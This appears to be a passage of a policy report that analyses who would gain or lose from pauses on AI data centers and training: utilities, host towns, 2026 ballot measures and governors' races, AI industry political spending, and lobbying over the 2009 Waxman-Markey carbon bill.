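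| Full halt | Payments from customers that default or whose contracts excuse them | Claim from the data centers, then ask regulators to charge everyone else |

Entergy would probably fight a construction pause hardest, because so much of its planned investment depends on one customer. AEP Ohio has less reason to fight one, because it has already operated under its own moratorium and has far fewer requests left to lose. Vistra, which supported a pause in Texas, differs from both because it has no regulated return on new plants to lose.

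Under a full halt, utilities and technology companies would be on the same side in Congress but on opposite sides in court. AEP Ohio would demand its minimum payments from Amazon or Google, which might argue that the government order excused them from paying. That argument would probably be harder to win than a similar one by Anthropic against a cloud supplier, because courts generally treat a tariff approved by regulators as binding law, not as an ordinary contract. Households would want the utility to win, since regulators could make them cover whatever it failed to collect.

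## Host communities, New York's construction pause and the votes of November 2026

A data center pays property tax to the place where it stands, so host communities should have a reason to defend it against a pause. American voters showed little sign of doing so in 2026. New York imposed the country's first statewide construction pause in July, and in November voters in nine states sided against data centers in local ballots. But most of those voters had no data center revenue to lose, and towns where construction had already begun mostly let it continue.

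### New York's pause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026, directing the state's environmental agency to stop issuing discretionary permits (those it is free to refuse) for any data center that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until another agency finishes a study of how data centers affect the grid, water supply, air quality and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026), a law firm's guide.

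At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, 50 megawatts can run roughly 25,000 to 33,000 AI chips. The order therefore covers sites large enough to train some leading models, but it applies equally to training and inference. It exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education. *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* (Hughes and Chayes, 2026) reports that it also exempts projects that already had permits to start building. Owners who had sunk the most money in New York thus kept their investment and gained some protection from new competitors. But they can't grow, because the order covers expansions as well as new sites (Kosek and Lee, 2026, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*).

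The public objections came mainly from people who hoped for future construction. Stacey Sikes, acting president of the Long Island Association, a business group, said investment would go elsewhere. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, called the pause a job-killer. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, accused Hochul of "saying no to the fastest-growing industry in the world". DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests were waiting for grid connections in the state in May, so a lot of work was at stake. Sikes has a good argument against a pause in a single state, because a developer can build in Pennsylvania instead. For the same reason, such a pause does little harm to the large cloud companies, which may be why they left the public objections to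 others.

Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, reports that the trade group Tech:NYC prefers Hochul's order to the stricter bill the state legislature passed on 4 June. Tech:NYC's members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The bill would pause permits for a year for sites of 20 megawatts or more and make data centers produce their own energy, some of it renewable. Hochul would let them pay a premium for power from the grid instead. Her order has a higher size threshold but still covers most of the proposals waiting for a connection, so Tech:NYC probably cares more about the energy rules and the exemptions. AI companies may have hoped that a mild rule would take the place of a harsh one, as critics suspected of Anthropic's leaked bill, so Tech:NYC's support doesn't show that they wanted a pause.

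Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill by 27 October, and she has until the end of the year to decide. In July, RCBizJournal, a local business publication, predicted that she would veto it. The bill passed the Senate by 44 to 16 and the Assembly by 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Those majorities are large enough to override a veto, which takes 42 votes in the Senate and 100 in the Assembly, but New York's legislators very rarely override a governor.

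Hochul had ruled out a moratorium as recently as May. Voters supported her moratorium by two to one in an August Siena University poll, so the reversal probably helped her. A single town that hopes to host a data center can also lead a governor to oppose a pause, as happened in Maine. The state's legislature approved a pause on most data center construction in April, as OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) reported, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project planned at a closed paper mill in Jay.

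### The November votes

The 40 local measures that went against data centers on 3 November differ greatly in strength. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a breakdown by the election website Ballotpedia that includes five full bans, 12 partial bans, three six-month moratoriums in Maine and two advisory votes in Illinois. The distinction between full and partial bans is not clear-cut. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in five Ohio communities alone, plus one each in California and Florida. Four other Ohio towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts.

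A score of 40 out of 41 overstates the hostility somewhat, because these votes tend to happen where opponents have already organised. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, found that citizens' petitions started more than half of the measures. But surveys also show opposition. Whalen (2026), in *Voters across the country reject data centers*, cites a University of Massachusetts poll in which only 11% of Americans said they would support an AI data center in their community, and 71% of Ohioans told pollsters at Bowling Green State University that they favoured a temporary ban on construction.

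These voters seem to defy Olson's prediction that large groups stay unorganised. The ballot explains much of their success. In a small town, a few hundred signatures can force a referendum, and voting on a data center takes little extra effort for someone who is already at the polls. A campaign called Conserve Ohio also helped many towns draft their measures, so each town didn't have to pay for its own legal work.

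Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes what three of the winners promised. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa would end subsidies and tax breaks for large developers, in addition to her moratorium. Keisha Lance Bottoms would pause construction in Georgia while the state studied its effects. Amy Acton's pause in Ohio would exempt developers who pay all their utility costs, use union labour and meet environmental standards.

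Greg Abbott, the defeated Texas governor, had stopped approving new grid connections in August while regulators audited proposed projects, and he later told the regulators to withhold permits too. Texans were therefore not choosing between a pause and no pause. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley backed a moratorium only after his Republican opponent pressed him to take a harder line. Of 34 winning governors, 32 support stronger regulation and 12 support bans or moratoriums, according to a count by the research project Data Center Watch, reported in *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

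How much data centers mattered to voters is less clear. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the Associated Press reported that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. Both can be true, because a voter can call several issues major factors. NBC's question also combined AI with data centers, so the 56% includes people who fear for their jobs but have no opinion about a local data center. In a Quinnipiac University poll of likely voters in New York, where Hochul had made her pause central to her campaign, 2% named AI data centers as their most important issue, compared with 22% for the economy and 19% for the cost of living.

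A governor therefore has room to compromise with developers, but local officials have less. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, voters recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it (Herrera, 2026, *After the midterms, Big Tech's AI data center problem is only getting*). Officials who decide on permits now have a personal reason to refuse them, however much tax a site would pay.

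### The federal bill

The main proposal for a national construction pause is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop new AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards. President Trump would almost certainly veto it, and Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him, so a pause remains more likely at the state level.

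If the bill became law, the pause would last until Congress passed another law. Owners could wait out a pause with a fixed end date, but under this one a company with half-built sites would have to lobby for safeguards, and would want weak ones that passed quickly. A company with many finished data centers could profit from a long argument about the wording.

### Towns with a site already under way

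Five places show how the stage of a project affects the vote.

| Place and date | Project | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin, April | Vantage campus, already approved | Require a public vote on large tax-financed development districts | Passed, 66% to 34% |
| Harwood, North Dakota, 3 November | Applied Digital campus under construction | Require independent review and a hearing for large projects | Failed, 105 to 325 |
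| Piqua, Ohio, 3 November | Meta site planned | Ban data centers | Passed |
| Clarksville, Arkansas, 1 December | Serverfarm site under construction | Allow up to $55 billion of bonds | Passed |
| Mandan, North Dakota, 15 December | Stark Power site planned | Ban sites of 25 megawatts or more | Vote still to come |

Harwood was the one exception to the national result on 3 November. Its measure would not have affected the two buildings that Applied Digital had already started, so anyone defending that local investment had little to fear from it. The mayor, Blake Hankey, said the vote was not a referendum on data centers, because the extra reviews would have burdened a small city and deterred other businesses. Residents who wanted the measure blame the campaign against it. According to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), the regional chamber of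 commerce and a group of residents paid for mailers, and Michael Swartz, who had pushed for the measure, thought the ballot summary made it sound more burdensome than it was. The town has fewer than 1,000 people, so a few mailers could reach everyone.

Swartz's group formed because residents had learned of the project only weeks before construction began. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'* that Hankey and the mayor of nearby Fargo had signed confidentiality agreements with the developer. Such secrecy lets developers spend money on construction before opponents can organise, and by the time Harwood voted, the vote applied only to later projects.

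Clarksville is a slightly clearer case, because residents had petitioned against the financing of a site where work had begun. Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*, reports that voters approved the financing. Its $55 billion ceiling is far more than the town could ever repay, but in deals of this type the company normally services the bonds, while the town only issues them in its name and holds legal title to the property. The company leases the property back and makes agreed payments instead of ordinary property tax. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, notes that the vote was not directly about whether to build, so some voters may have thought the site was coming anyway and preferred to be paid.

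Port Washington's voters also left their existing project alone, but they wanted a say over the next one. Under the new rule, the city must hold a vote before it creates a tax incremental district worth or costing $10 million or more, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Such a district uses the extra property tax from a development to pay for the roads and pipes built for it, so schools and other services may wait years for their share.

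This evidence is thin and comes from small places, but it suggests that a town will protect a project already under way without welcoming another. Residents already live with the noise of the first site and receive its payments. A second site would bring more of both, and the owner of the first may not want it either.

### Who collects the money

Loudoun County, Virginia, depends on data centers more than almost any other place in the world. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's auditor, reported in 2024 that data centers supplied up to 31% of local revenue in the state's five most established markets, with the highest share in Loudoun. County officials expected nearly $900 million from data centers in the 2025 fiscal year. That is about $6,000 for each of the county's roughly 150,000 households, which residents would otherwise have to pay in tax or lose in services.

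Even Loudoun has restricted growth. In March 2025, after residents complained about noise, power lines and data centers close to their homes, its supervisors ended a rule that had let developers build data centers in many areas without the board's approval. Anyone who had bought land relying on the old rule now needed that approval. Existing data centers kept operating and paying taxes as before.

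State governments have a weaker interest in data centers than counties do. Many states exempt servers from sales tax to attract data centers. By JLARC's count, Virginia gave up $928 million this way in the 2023 fiscal year, while the counties collected the property tax. The exemption costs a state money only on data centers that would have come without it, and nobody knows how many would have. Hochul is discussing ending New York's exemption with legislators, and Crowley supports abolishing Wisconsin's. States that collect little from data centers have less to lose by pausing them.

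Landowners stand to gain from construction more directly than anyone else in a host community. Suppose a farmer's 320 acres are worth $10,000 an acre as farmland and $60,000 to a data center developer. A construction pause before the sale puts the $16 million difference at risk, but the farmer loses nothing if the pause comes after payment. Landowners can also organise easily, since a large site may involve only a few dozen of them. In Prince William County, next to Loudoun, owners of farms and houses along one road jointly sought permission in 2021 to use about 2,100 acres for data centers. The county agreed in 2023, but neighbours sued, and a judge voided the decision in 2025.

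Building-trades unions also have an interest in future construction. JLARC found that a large data center employs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and only about 50 afterwards. These unions would therefore fight a construction pause harder than any other measure, and a training pause would matter to them only if it reduced orders for new buildings. Acton's plan in Ohio gives them a reason to accept a pause, because it would exempt projects with union labour and their members would get a larger share of the work that went ahead.

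The industry hopes host communities will speak up for it. After the election, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, warned that moratoriums could cost these communities tax revenue and payments from technology companies. That warning should persuade people in Loudoun, which already receives such money, but it may be less persuasive in towns that never have.

### Power, water and a training pause

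Most people affected by a data center live outside the place that taxes it. The property tax goes to one county or town, while the cost of new power plants can spread across a utility's whole territory. A river or aquifer can also serve several counties. In Texas, Clayton Tucker won the race for agriculture commissioner after promising to fight data centers, and said ranchers everywhere had told him they feared for their water. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people he visited almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. These neighbours bear burdens without receiving the tax revenue, so a statewide pause is much easier to win than a vote in a town that already collects it.

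In Memphis, Tennessee, groups led by Black residents challenged pollution from xAI's data center well before the national backlash, and Mahoney describes the present opposition as partly an extension of their campaign. Opponents elsewhere also object to noise, the loss of farmland and secrecy about new projects.

A training pause would do very little for these people, because data centers would still use power and water for inference and make as much fan noise. It might lead to fewer new sites if demand weakened, but a construction pause is a far more direct remedy for a voter who wants lower electricity bills. Local measures accordingly set limits in megawatts, acres, gallons or dollars, which don't distinguish a cluster that trains a dangerous model from one that answers customers' questions.

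Some of the same voters might still support a training pause because they fear AI itself. Herrera cites polls by the Pew Research Center in which most Americans opposed data centers and more felt fearful than hopeful about AI. Those who hold both views could join a wider campaign. But the November votes don't measure how many would, and supporters of a training pause would be unwise to count all 40 victories as support for one. A developer could separate voters with local complaints from those who fear AI by paying for its own power plant and recycling its water, which would address the complaints without slowing AI.

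### If existing sites were switched off

A full halt would divide these groups differently, because it would cut revenue that existing hosts already spend. Loudoun's revenue would fall gradually, because Virginia counties tax computers on a value that declines with age, whether or not anyone is using them. Suppose a county assesses servers at 50% of their purchase price in the first year, then 40%, 30%, 20%, and 10% from the fifth year on, roughly as Loudoun does, and taxes that value at 4%. If owners have bought $1 billion of servers in each of the past five years, the county receives $60 million a year. After one year without new purchases it would receive $44 million, and after two years $32 million, even if every owner paid in full. Owners would probably also ask for lower assessments, arguing that idle chips were nearly worthless.

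By the same calculation, a limit on chip sales could hurt Loudoun almost as much as a full halt, while a construction pause would leave most of this revenue intact as long as existing sites could replace their servers. A county that had lobbied for a construction pause might therefore lobby against a limit on chip sales.

School districts would be among the first to lose money, since schools take a large share of local property tax. State aid might eventually replace some of it. Virginia gives less aid to richer localities, but it recalculates their wealth only every two years and from older figures, so a county could lose its data center revenue well before its aid went up. If Loudoun lost half of its $900 million in data center revenue, the shortfall would be about $3,000 a household each year, far more than the $8 a month that Entergy's customers might owe for unneeded power plants. Households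 facing a loss that large would complain, and their county government already has lawyers and lobbyists to act for them. Loudoun would probably ask the state and federal governments for compensation first, and for an early end to the halt if it didn't get any.

Other groups would have less reason to fight a halt. Landowners who had sold would be unaffected, and those still hoping to sell would already have lost their chance under a construction pause. Unions would lose new work but could accept a halt that came with other building projects, such as power lines or housing. Neighbours would get the quiet they had asked for, although some might turn against the halt if regulators added the cost of idle power plants to their bills.

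Newer hosts such as Harwood and Clarksville would fall between Loudoun and its neighbours, depending on how much of their budget the site supported. The timing of payments would matter too. Hochul's administration suggests that a data center should provide its host with $1 million of benefits for each megawatt it uses, or $50 million for a 50-megawatt site. A town that received the whole sum at the start would have nothing further to lose from a halt, while one that received $2.5 million a year for 20 years would have a reason to defend the site until the payments ended.

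## AI industry money in the 2026 US elections

Donations from the AI industry in the 2026 elections did not closely track the capital that a pause would endanger. Of Nvidia and the large cloud companies, which have the most such capital, only Meta was among the biggest donors. Most of the other large gifts on record came from two venture capitalists and from the president of OpenAI and his wife. Those gifts mainly funded a fight against state laws on AI models.

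### Who gave, and to whom

AI money reached congressional races mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI-funded super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to data from the tracker Tech Influence Watch cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). That is about 2% of all outside spending in the congressional elections.

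Leading the Future, the largest political spending network, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Both networks have one arm that backs Democrats and one that backs Republicans.

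*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given at least $20 million to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it goes to elections. That condition restrains the network less than it seems to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its non-election work, which leaves other donors free to fund candidates.

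Meta set up its own committees, mainly for state races, and gave them $65 million. It took $25 million back before the election, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, October 2026).

Supporters of light regulation probably spent less on congressional candidates than supporters of safeguards. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted just over $29 million in spending by pro-AI groups by late October, with $18.5 million spent on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Leading the Future added a few million dollars at most in the final days. If both counts classify the committees the same way, more than half of the $79 million came from supporters of safeguards.

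Much of the industry's money went to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors, rather than to candidates for Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz have together given these groups over $180 million, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The Intercept found that the super PAC Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

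### What the donors own

| Donor | Main asset | Pause that would hurt most | Largest known gifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andreessen and Horowitz | Venture stakes in start-ups | Full halt, or a long training pause | $50 million to Leading the Future |
| The Brockmans | Shares in OpenAI | Full halt or training pause | $25 million to Leading the Future |
| Amodei | Shares in Anthropic | Full halt or training pause | $1 million to Public First |
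| Anthropic | AI models, and contracts for rented chips | Full halt or training pause | At least $20 million to a nonprofit, none for elections |
| Meta | Data centers and leases | Full halt | $65 million to its own committees, less $25 million returned |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet | Data centers rented to others | Full halt | None among the leading donors |
| Nvidia | Chip designs and supply contracts | Full halt or construction pause | None among the leading donors |
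| Utilities | Power plants and lines | Construction pause | None among the leading donors |

Apart from Meta, the largest donors are not the owners with the most to lose from a pause. Nvidia sells data center products at a rate of about $430 billion a year and would lose nearly all of that in a full halt. Many start-ups backed by venture capitalists sell software built on existing models, so they could keep operating through a training pause. It is unclear how much of Meta's giving reflects what it would lose, since it also has reasons to want friendly state legislators when they write rules on social media and children.

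Personal wealth explains part of this. Campaign Legal Center puts OpenAI's value at close to $1 trillion. If a training pause cut that by a third, an executive who owned 1% of the company would lose about $3.3 billion, so a $25 million gift would pay for itself if it made the pause less likely by 0.76 percentage points. But by the same arithmetic Nvidia should give far more, so the size of the stake can't be the whole explanation. The pattern fits Barnett's view that opposition to restraint comes more from leaders' belief in advanced AI than from the capital they manage.

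The owners of chips, data centers and power plants may prefer to give to the president, who can grant an export licence or veto a bill. Tech companies made seven-figure donations to Trump's inauguration and provided most of the money for his $300 million White House ballroom, according to *The AI Election* (2026), a report by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of the industry. The donor list that the White House released in October 2025 included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Micron and NextEra Energy, which owns a large Florida utility. Some of them may also have given to nonprofits that don't disclose their donors, so their absence from election filings doesn't prove that they stayed out of the elections.

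### State AI laws and construction pauses

Leading the Future spent most heavily against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who ran for Congress. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law imposes some costs on OpenAI but doesn't shut down any data centers. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. This money should therefore not be counted as spending against a pause.

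The network's newer affiliates come closer. On 31 August its allied nonprofit, Build American AI, announced a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The nonprofit had about $50 million and also started a super PAC called Building the Future (Curi (2026), in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*). According to Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, a possible moratorium had come up in both parties' primaries for governor of Kansas, and OpenAI plans large data centers in Ohio and Wisconsin. Brockman, one of Build American AI's backers, therefore had a fairly direct financial interest in those two states.

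Build American AI named Texas as a model for other states, although Governor Abbott had just paused new grid approvals there. The group liked his demand that data centers pay for their own infrastructure. It may accept a short pause if it expects tolerable rules afterwards, as the New York trade group Tech:NYC did with Governor Hochul's order.

The clearest campaign against a construction pause comes from the American Infrastructure Alliance. OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese investor SoftBank formed it in September with labor unions. Its first task is to stop states from blocking data centers, according to *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026). *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance itself says it wants to work with governments on standards and guardrails.

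The alliance's members match the theory's predicted losers much more closely than the super PAC donors do. Blackstone owns data centers and has made loans to CoreWeave secured by CoreWeave's chips. SoftBank has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI and is developing sites for it. Construction unions would lose work as soon as building stopped.

The large cloud companies also pay for this kind of advocacy through their trade association, the Data Center Coalition. Since 2024 the coalition has set up advocacy groups in eight states under names such as Virginia Connects and Texas Connects. Their ads in five of those states have nearly 54 million YouTube views, according to Moore. This suggests that Amazon and Microsoft would not welcome a construction pause, even though it would make their finished sites scarcer. They seem to value the sites they haven't built yet more than that scarcity,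 or to doubt that a legislature would stop at a pause that suited them.

No large committee appears to have campaigned against a training pause. The industry may see little need to, since few candidates proposed one. Ads against a pause could also introduce voters to the idea.

### What lobbying disclosures leave out

Companies that lobby the federal government report their total lobbying spending each quarter and list the bills and subjects they lobbied on, but they don't divide the total among them. If a cloud company reports $5 million and lists 20 subjects, one of which is the Sanders bill for a construction pause, it might have spent $5,000 on that bill or almost the entire sum. The forms also don't show which side the company took. They leave out most advertising aimed at the public and the company's lobbying of state governments, where most proposals for a construction pause have been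 made.

Comparisons between companies are also misleading. In 2024 Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million, Anthropic $720,000 and Nvidia $640,000. Meta's lead reflects years of disputes over privacy, competition and children's safety. Nvidia spent less than Anthropic although it was a much larger company.

Changes in a company's lobbying spending over time, such as Nvidia's increase when export controls threatened its sales, are much more informative than a single quarter's total. Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern Company each spent more between April and June 2026 than OpenAI did in all of 2024, but both utilities owned power plants and lines long before the AI boom, and they lobby on many issues besides data centers.

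Writers also use "lobbying" loosely. NYU Stern's *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) puts spending by Meta and OpenAI against AI regulation at tens of millions of dollars. For OpenAI, that must include political donations such as Brockman's, because the company reported spending much less on federal lobbying.

### What the money bought

Leading the Future gained little from winning the most expensive contest. In June's Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, the network spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Future candidates might still conclude that writing an AI law is politically dangerous. Bores thinks the spending drew attention to AI as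 an issue.

Leading the Future spent only about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats. Four closer races illustrate where both networks spent their money.

| Race | AI super PAC money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from American Mission and Building the Future | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican), from Leading the Future's network | Flint lost |
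| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), from Leading the Future's network; $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican), from Public First's | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), from Public First's network | Ricketts won |

In South Carolina the industry's money may have backfired, because it gave Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, something to attack. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and put up a website of that name (Data Center Darline (2026)), which named the super PAC's donors and quoted Graham as saying "I just said I'm for data centers".

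This helps to explain why the industry pulled back just as construction pauses became more likely. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election while holding $34 million, and Meta had already taken back its $25 million. Data center owners had more to lose from a pause, but a donation can make a pause more likely if voters resent the donor. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

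The industry has continued its advocacy since the elections. Build American AI plans to expand its campaign as state legislatures draft bills for 2027. Six days after the vote, another nonprofit, Data Centers Work, began promoting Alabama's data center law and Meta's campus in Montgomery as models (Everett (2026), in *Data Centers Work*).

Candidates and parties advertised far more about data centers than the industry did. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads mentioning data centers, according to figures from the ad tracker AdImpact in Associated Press' *AI data centres took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, so their share was at least $285 million, over three times what all the AI super PACs spent on congressional candidates. Tech Oversight gives a much lower estimate of $60 million for ads about AI and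 holding technology companies to account, but it leaves out many ads that tied the companies to the cost of living.

The Democratic ads helped solve the collective action problem that Olson describes, because candidates who wanted households' votes paid for a national campaign that the households were unlikely to fund themselves.

### Why win rates are poor evidence

Super PACs can raise their win rates by backing candidates who are already sure to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and a model for the AI networks, boasted of winning about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half its money backed losing candidates.

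Crypto and AI super PACs were on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of the losing money was spent on the Ohio Senate race by Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, so this losing record, like a winning one, is weak evidence about AI.

Whether a committee's candidates won depended far more on their party than on the industry the committee represented. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), the main Republican super PAC for Senate races spent 3% of its $345 million on the winning side, while its Democratic counterpart spent all of its $281 million there. Republicans lost almost every close race, so a network that backed them in those races was bound to do badly. In the Florida race, the pro-safety network was the one that backed the Republican, and it lost.

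Mollman reports in Newsweek that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them. Party could explain this difference, because Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on Newsweek's data center scale, which runs from one (sceptic) to five (booster).

Suppose each party has 200 members up for re-election, and 80% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats support data centers, while the rest oppose them. Republicans lose 10% of their seats and Democrats 2.5%, and within each party supporters and opponents do equally well. Then 17 of the 200 supporters would lose, compared with 8 of the 200 opponents. Supporters would be about twice as likely to lose even though no voter cared about data centers. Comparing Republicans who supported data centers with Republicans in similar districts who didn't would give a much better estimate of the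 electoral effect of supporting them.

Election results also don't measure influence over people already in office, which is what donors most want. A legislator may drop a bill for fear of what a super PAC with $20 million in the bank might spend in the next primary, and that effect would not show up in any win rate. White argues that much of the crypto committees' power came from this fear and that their losses have reduced it. State legislative votes on construction pauses in 2027 will be a better test of the AI industry's influence, particularly if legislators who received industry money vote differently from colleagues in the same party who received none.

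## Lobbying by expected losers over the 2009 US carbon-pricing bill

An owner deciding how much to spend against a pause would want to know how much the money would change the odds of one. That effect can't be estimated from the AI industry's election spending, but two economists have estimated the effect of lobbying on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have put a price on carbon emissions across most of the American economy.

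The bill, named after the Democratic congressmen Henry Waxman and Ed Markey, would have limited greenhouse gas emissions to 17% below the 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. Companies would have needed a permit for every ton they emitted and could have traded permits, so the market would have set a price for emitting. The House passed the bill 219 to 212 on 26 June 2009, according to the Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *Distribution of Allowances under the American Clean Energy and Security Act (Waxman-Markey)* (2009). In the Senate, supporters needed 60 of the 100 votes to stop opponents from blocking it. Democrats lost their 60th seat in January 2010. Lindsey Graham, a Republican who had joined the effort, withdrew on 23 April, and the Senate abandoned the bill in July.

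Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*. Meng and Rode (2019) estimate in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* that lobbying by both sides together cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points.

### From betting odds to a company's stake

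Lobbying forms don't show whether a company wants a bill to pass, so Meng and Rode used share prices to work out which companies stood to lose. From May 2009 to the end of 2010, the betting website Intrade ran a contract that in effect paid $1 if the United States enacted a system of tradable emission permits by 31 December 2010, so a price of 40 cents implied a 40% chance of enactment.

The method compares changes in that price with changes in each company's share price. Meng (2014), in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, an early draft of the work, used two-day changes and removed the movement that normal market conditions would explain. What remains should follow this relation:

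unexplained share return = γ × change in the bill's probability + noise

γ is the proportion of its value that the company would gain or lose if the bill were certain to pass. If the bill's chance of passing rises by 10 percentage points and the company's share price falls 0.5% more than expected, γ is about −5%. A single observation like this is weak evidence, so the draft estimated γ over 111 two-day periods. It found that the bill would have cost listed companies $150 billion in total, or roughly 1% of their value.

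Meng and Rode then matched each company's expected gain or loss to its lobbying records. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) lists Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the expected losers, and General Electric and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric among the expected winners. Companies with more to gain or lose spent more on lobbying.

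The last step is the least direct, because one bill has only one outcome and nobody can observe how much each dollar changed its chances. Meng and Rode infer this effect from a game-theoretic model in which companies lobby in their own interest. In models of this kind, a company with $1 billion at stake stops spending once another $1 million would change the bill's chances by less than 0.1 percentage points. Its spending therefore indicates how effective its lobbying is, provided the company judges that effectiveness correctly.

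The model implied that losers lobbied more effectively than winners, and that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42% (Fernandez (2019), in *Climate Undermined by Lobbying*). The 42% is well above the Intrade contract's average price of 24 cents, so it presumably describes the bill's prospects before they faded. Earlier research had estimated the worldwide climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion. Meng and Rode attributed 13% of that, or about $60 billion in 2018 dollars, to lobbying.

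The private return on lobbying also looks very large. If listed companies stood to lose $150 billion, a 13-percentage-point fall in the bill's chances was worth nearly $20 billion to their shareholders, about 28 times what both sides spent. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy* reports that each extra dollar bought less influence than the one before, which may explain why companies didn't spend more. Free riding would also have held spending down.

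### Whether losers really had an advantage

The theory of asymmetric lobbying predicts that losers will lobby harder than winners, but winners spent more on this bill, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. The study therefore supports only the narrower claim that losers lobbied more effectively per dollar. Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss that losers may have been better at organising, at learning how the bill would affect them, or at lobbying on related issues, but they lacked the data to decide among these explanations.

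Senate rules may also have helped opponents. Supporters needed 60 senators, so 41 could block the bill. A national AI pause would face the same obstacle, but a governor could stop issuing permits without a vote.

The advantage itself is uncertain. In the 2014 draft, Meng found no significant difference between the two sides. He estimated that 1% more lobbying went with a 0.36% larger gain among winners and a 0.45% smaller loss among losers. The draft counted all the money on any form that named the bill or a related one, even if the form listed other subjects, for a total of $1.5 billion. The later total is about half that, presumably because it left out more of the unrelated spending. The advantage may therefore depend on how researchers divide up the spending.

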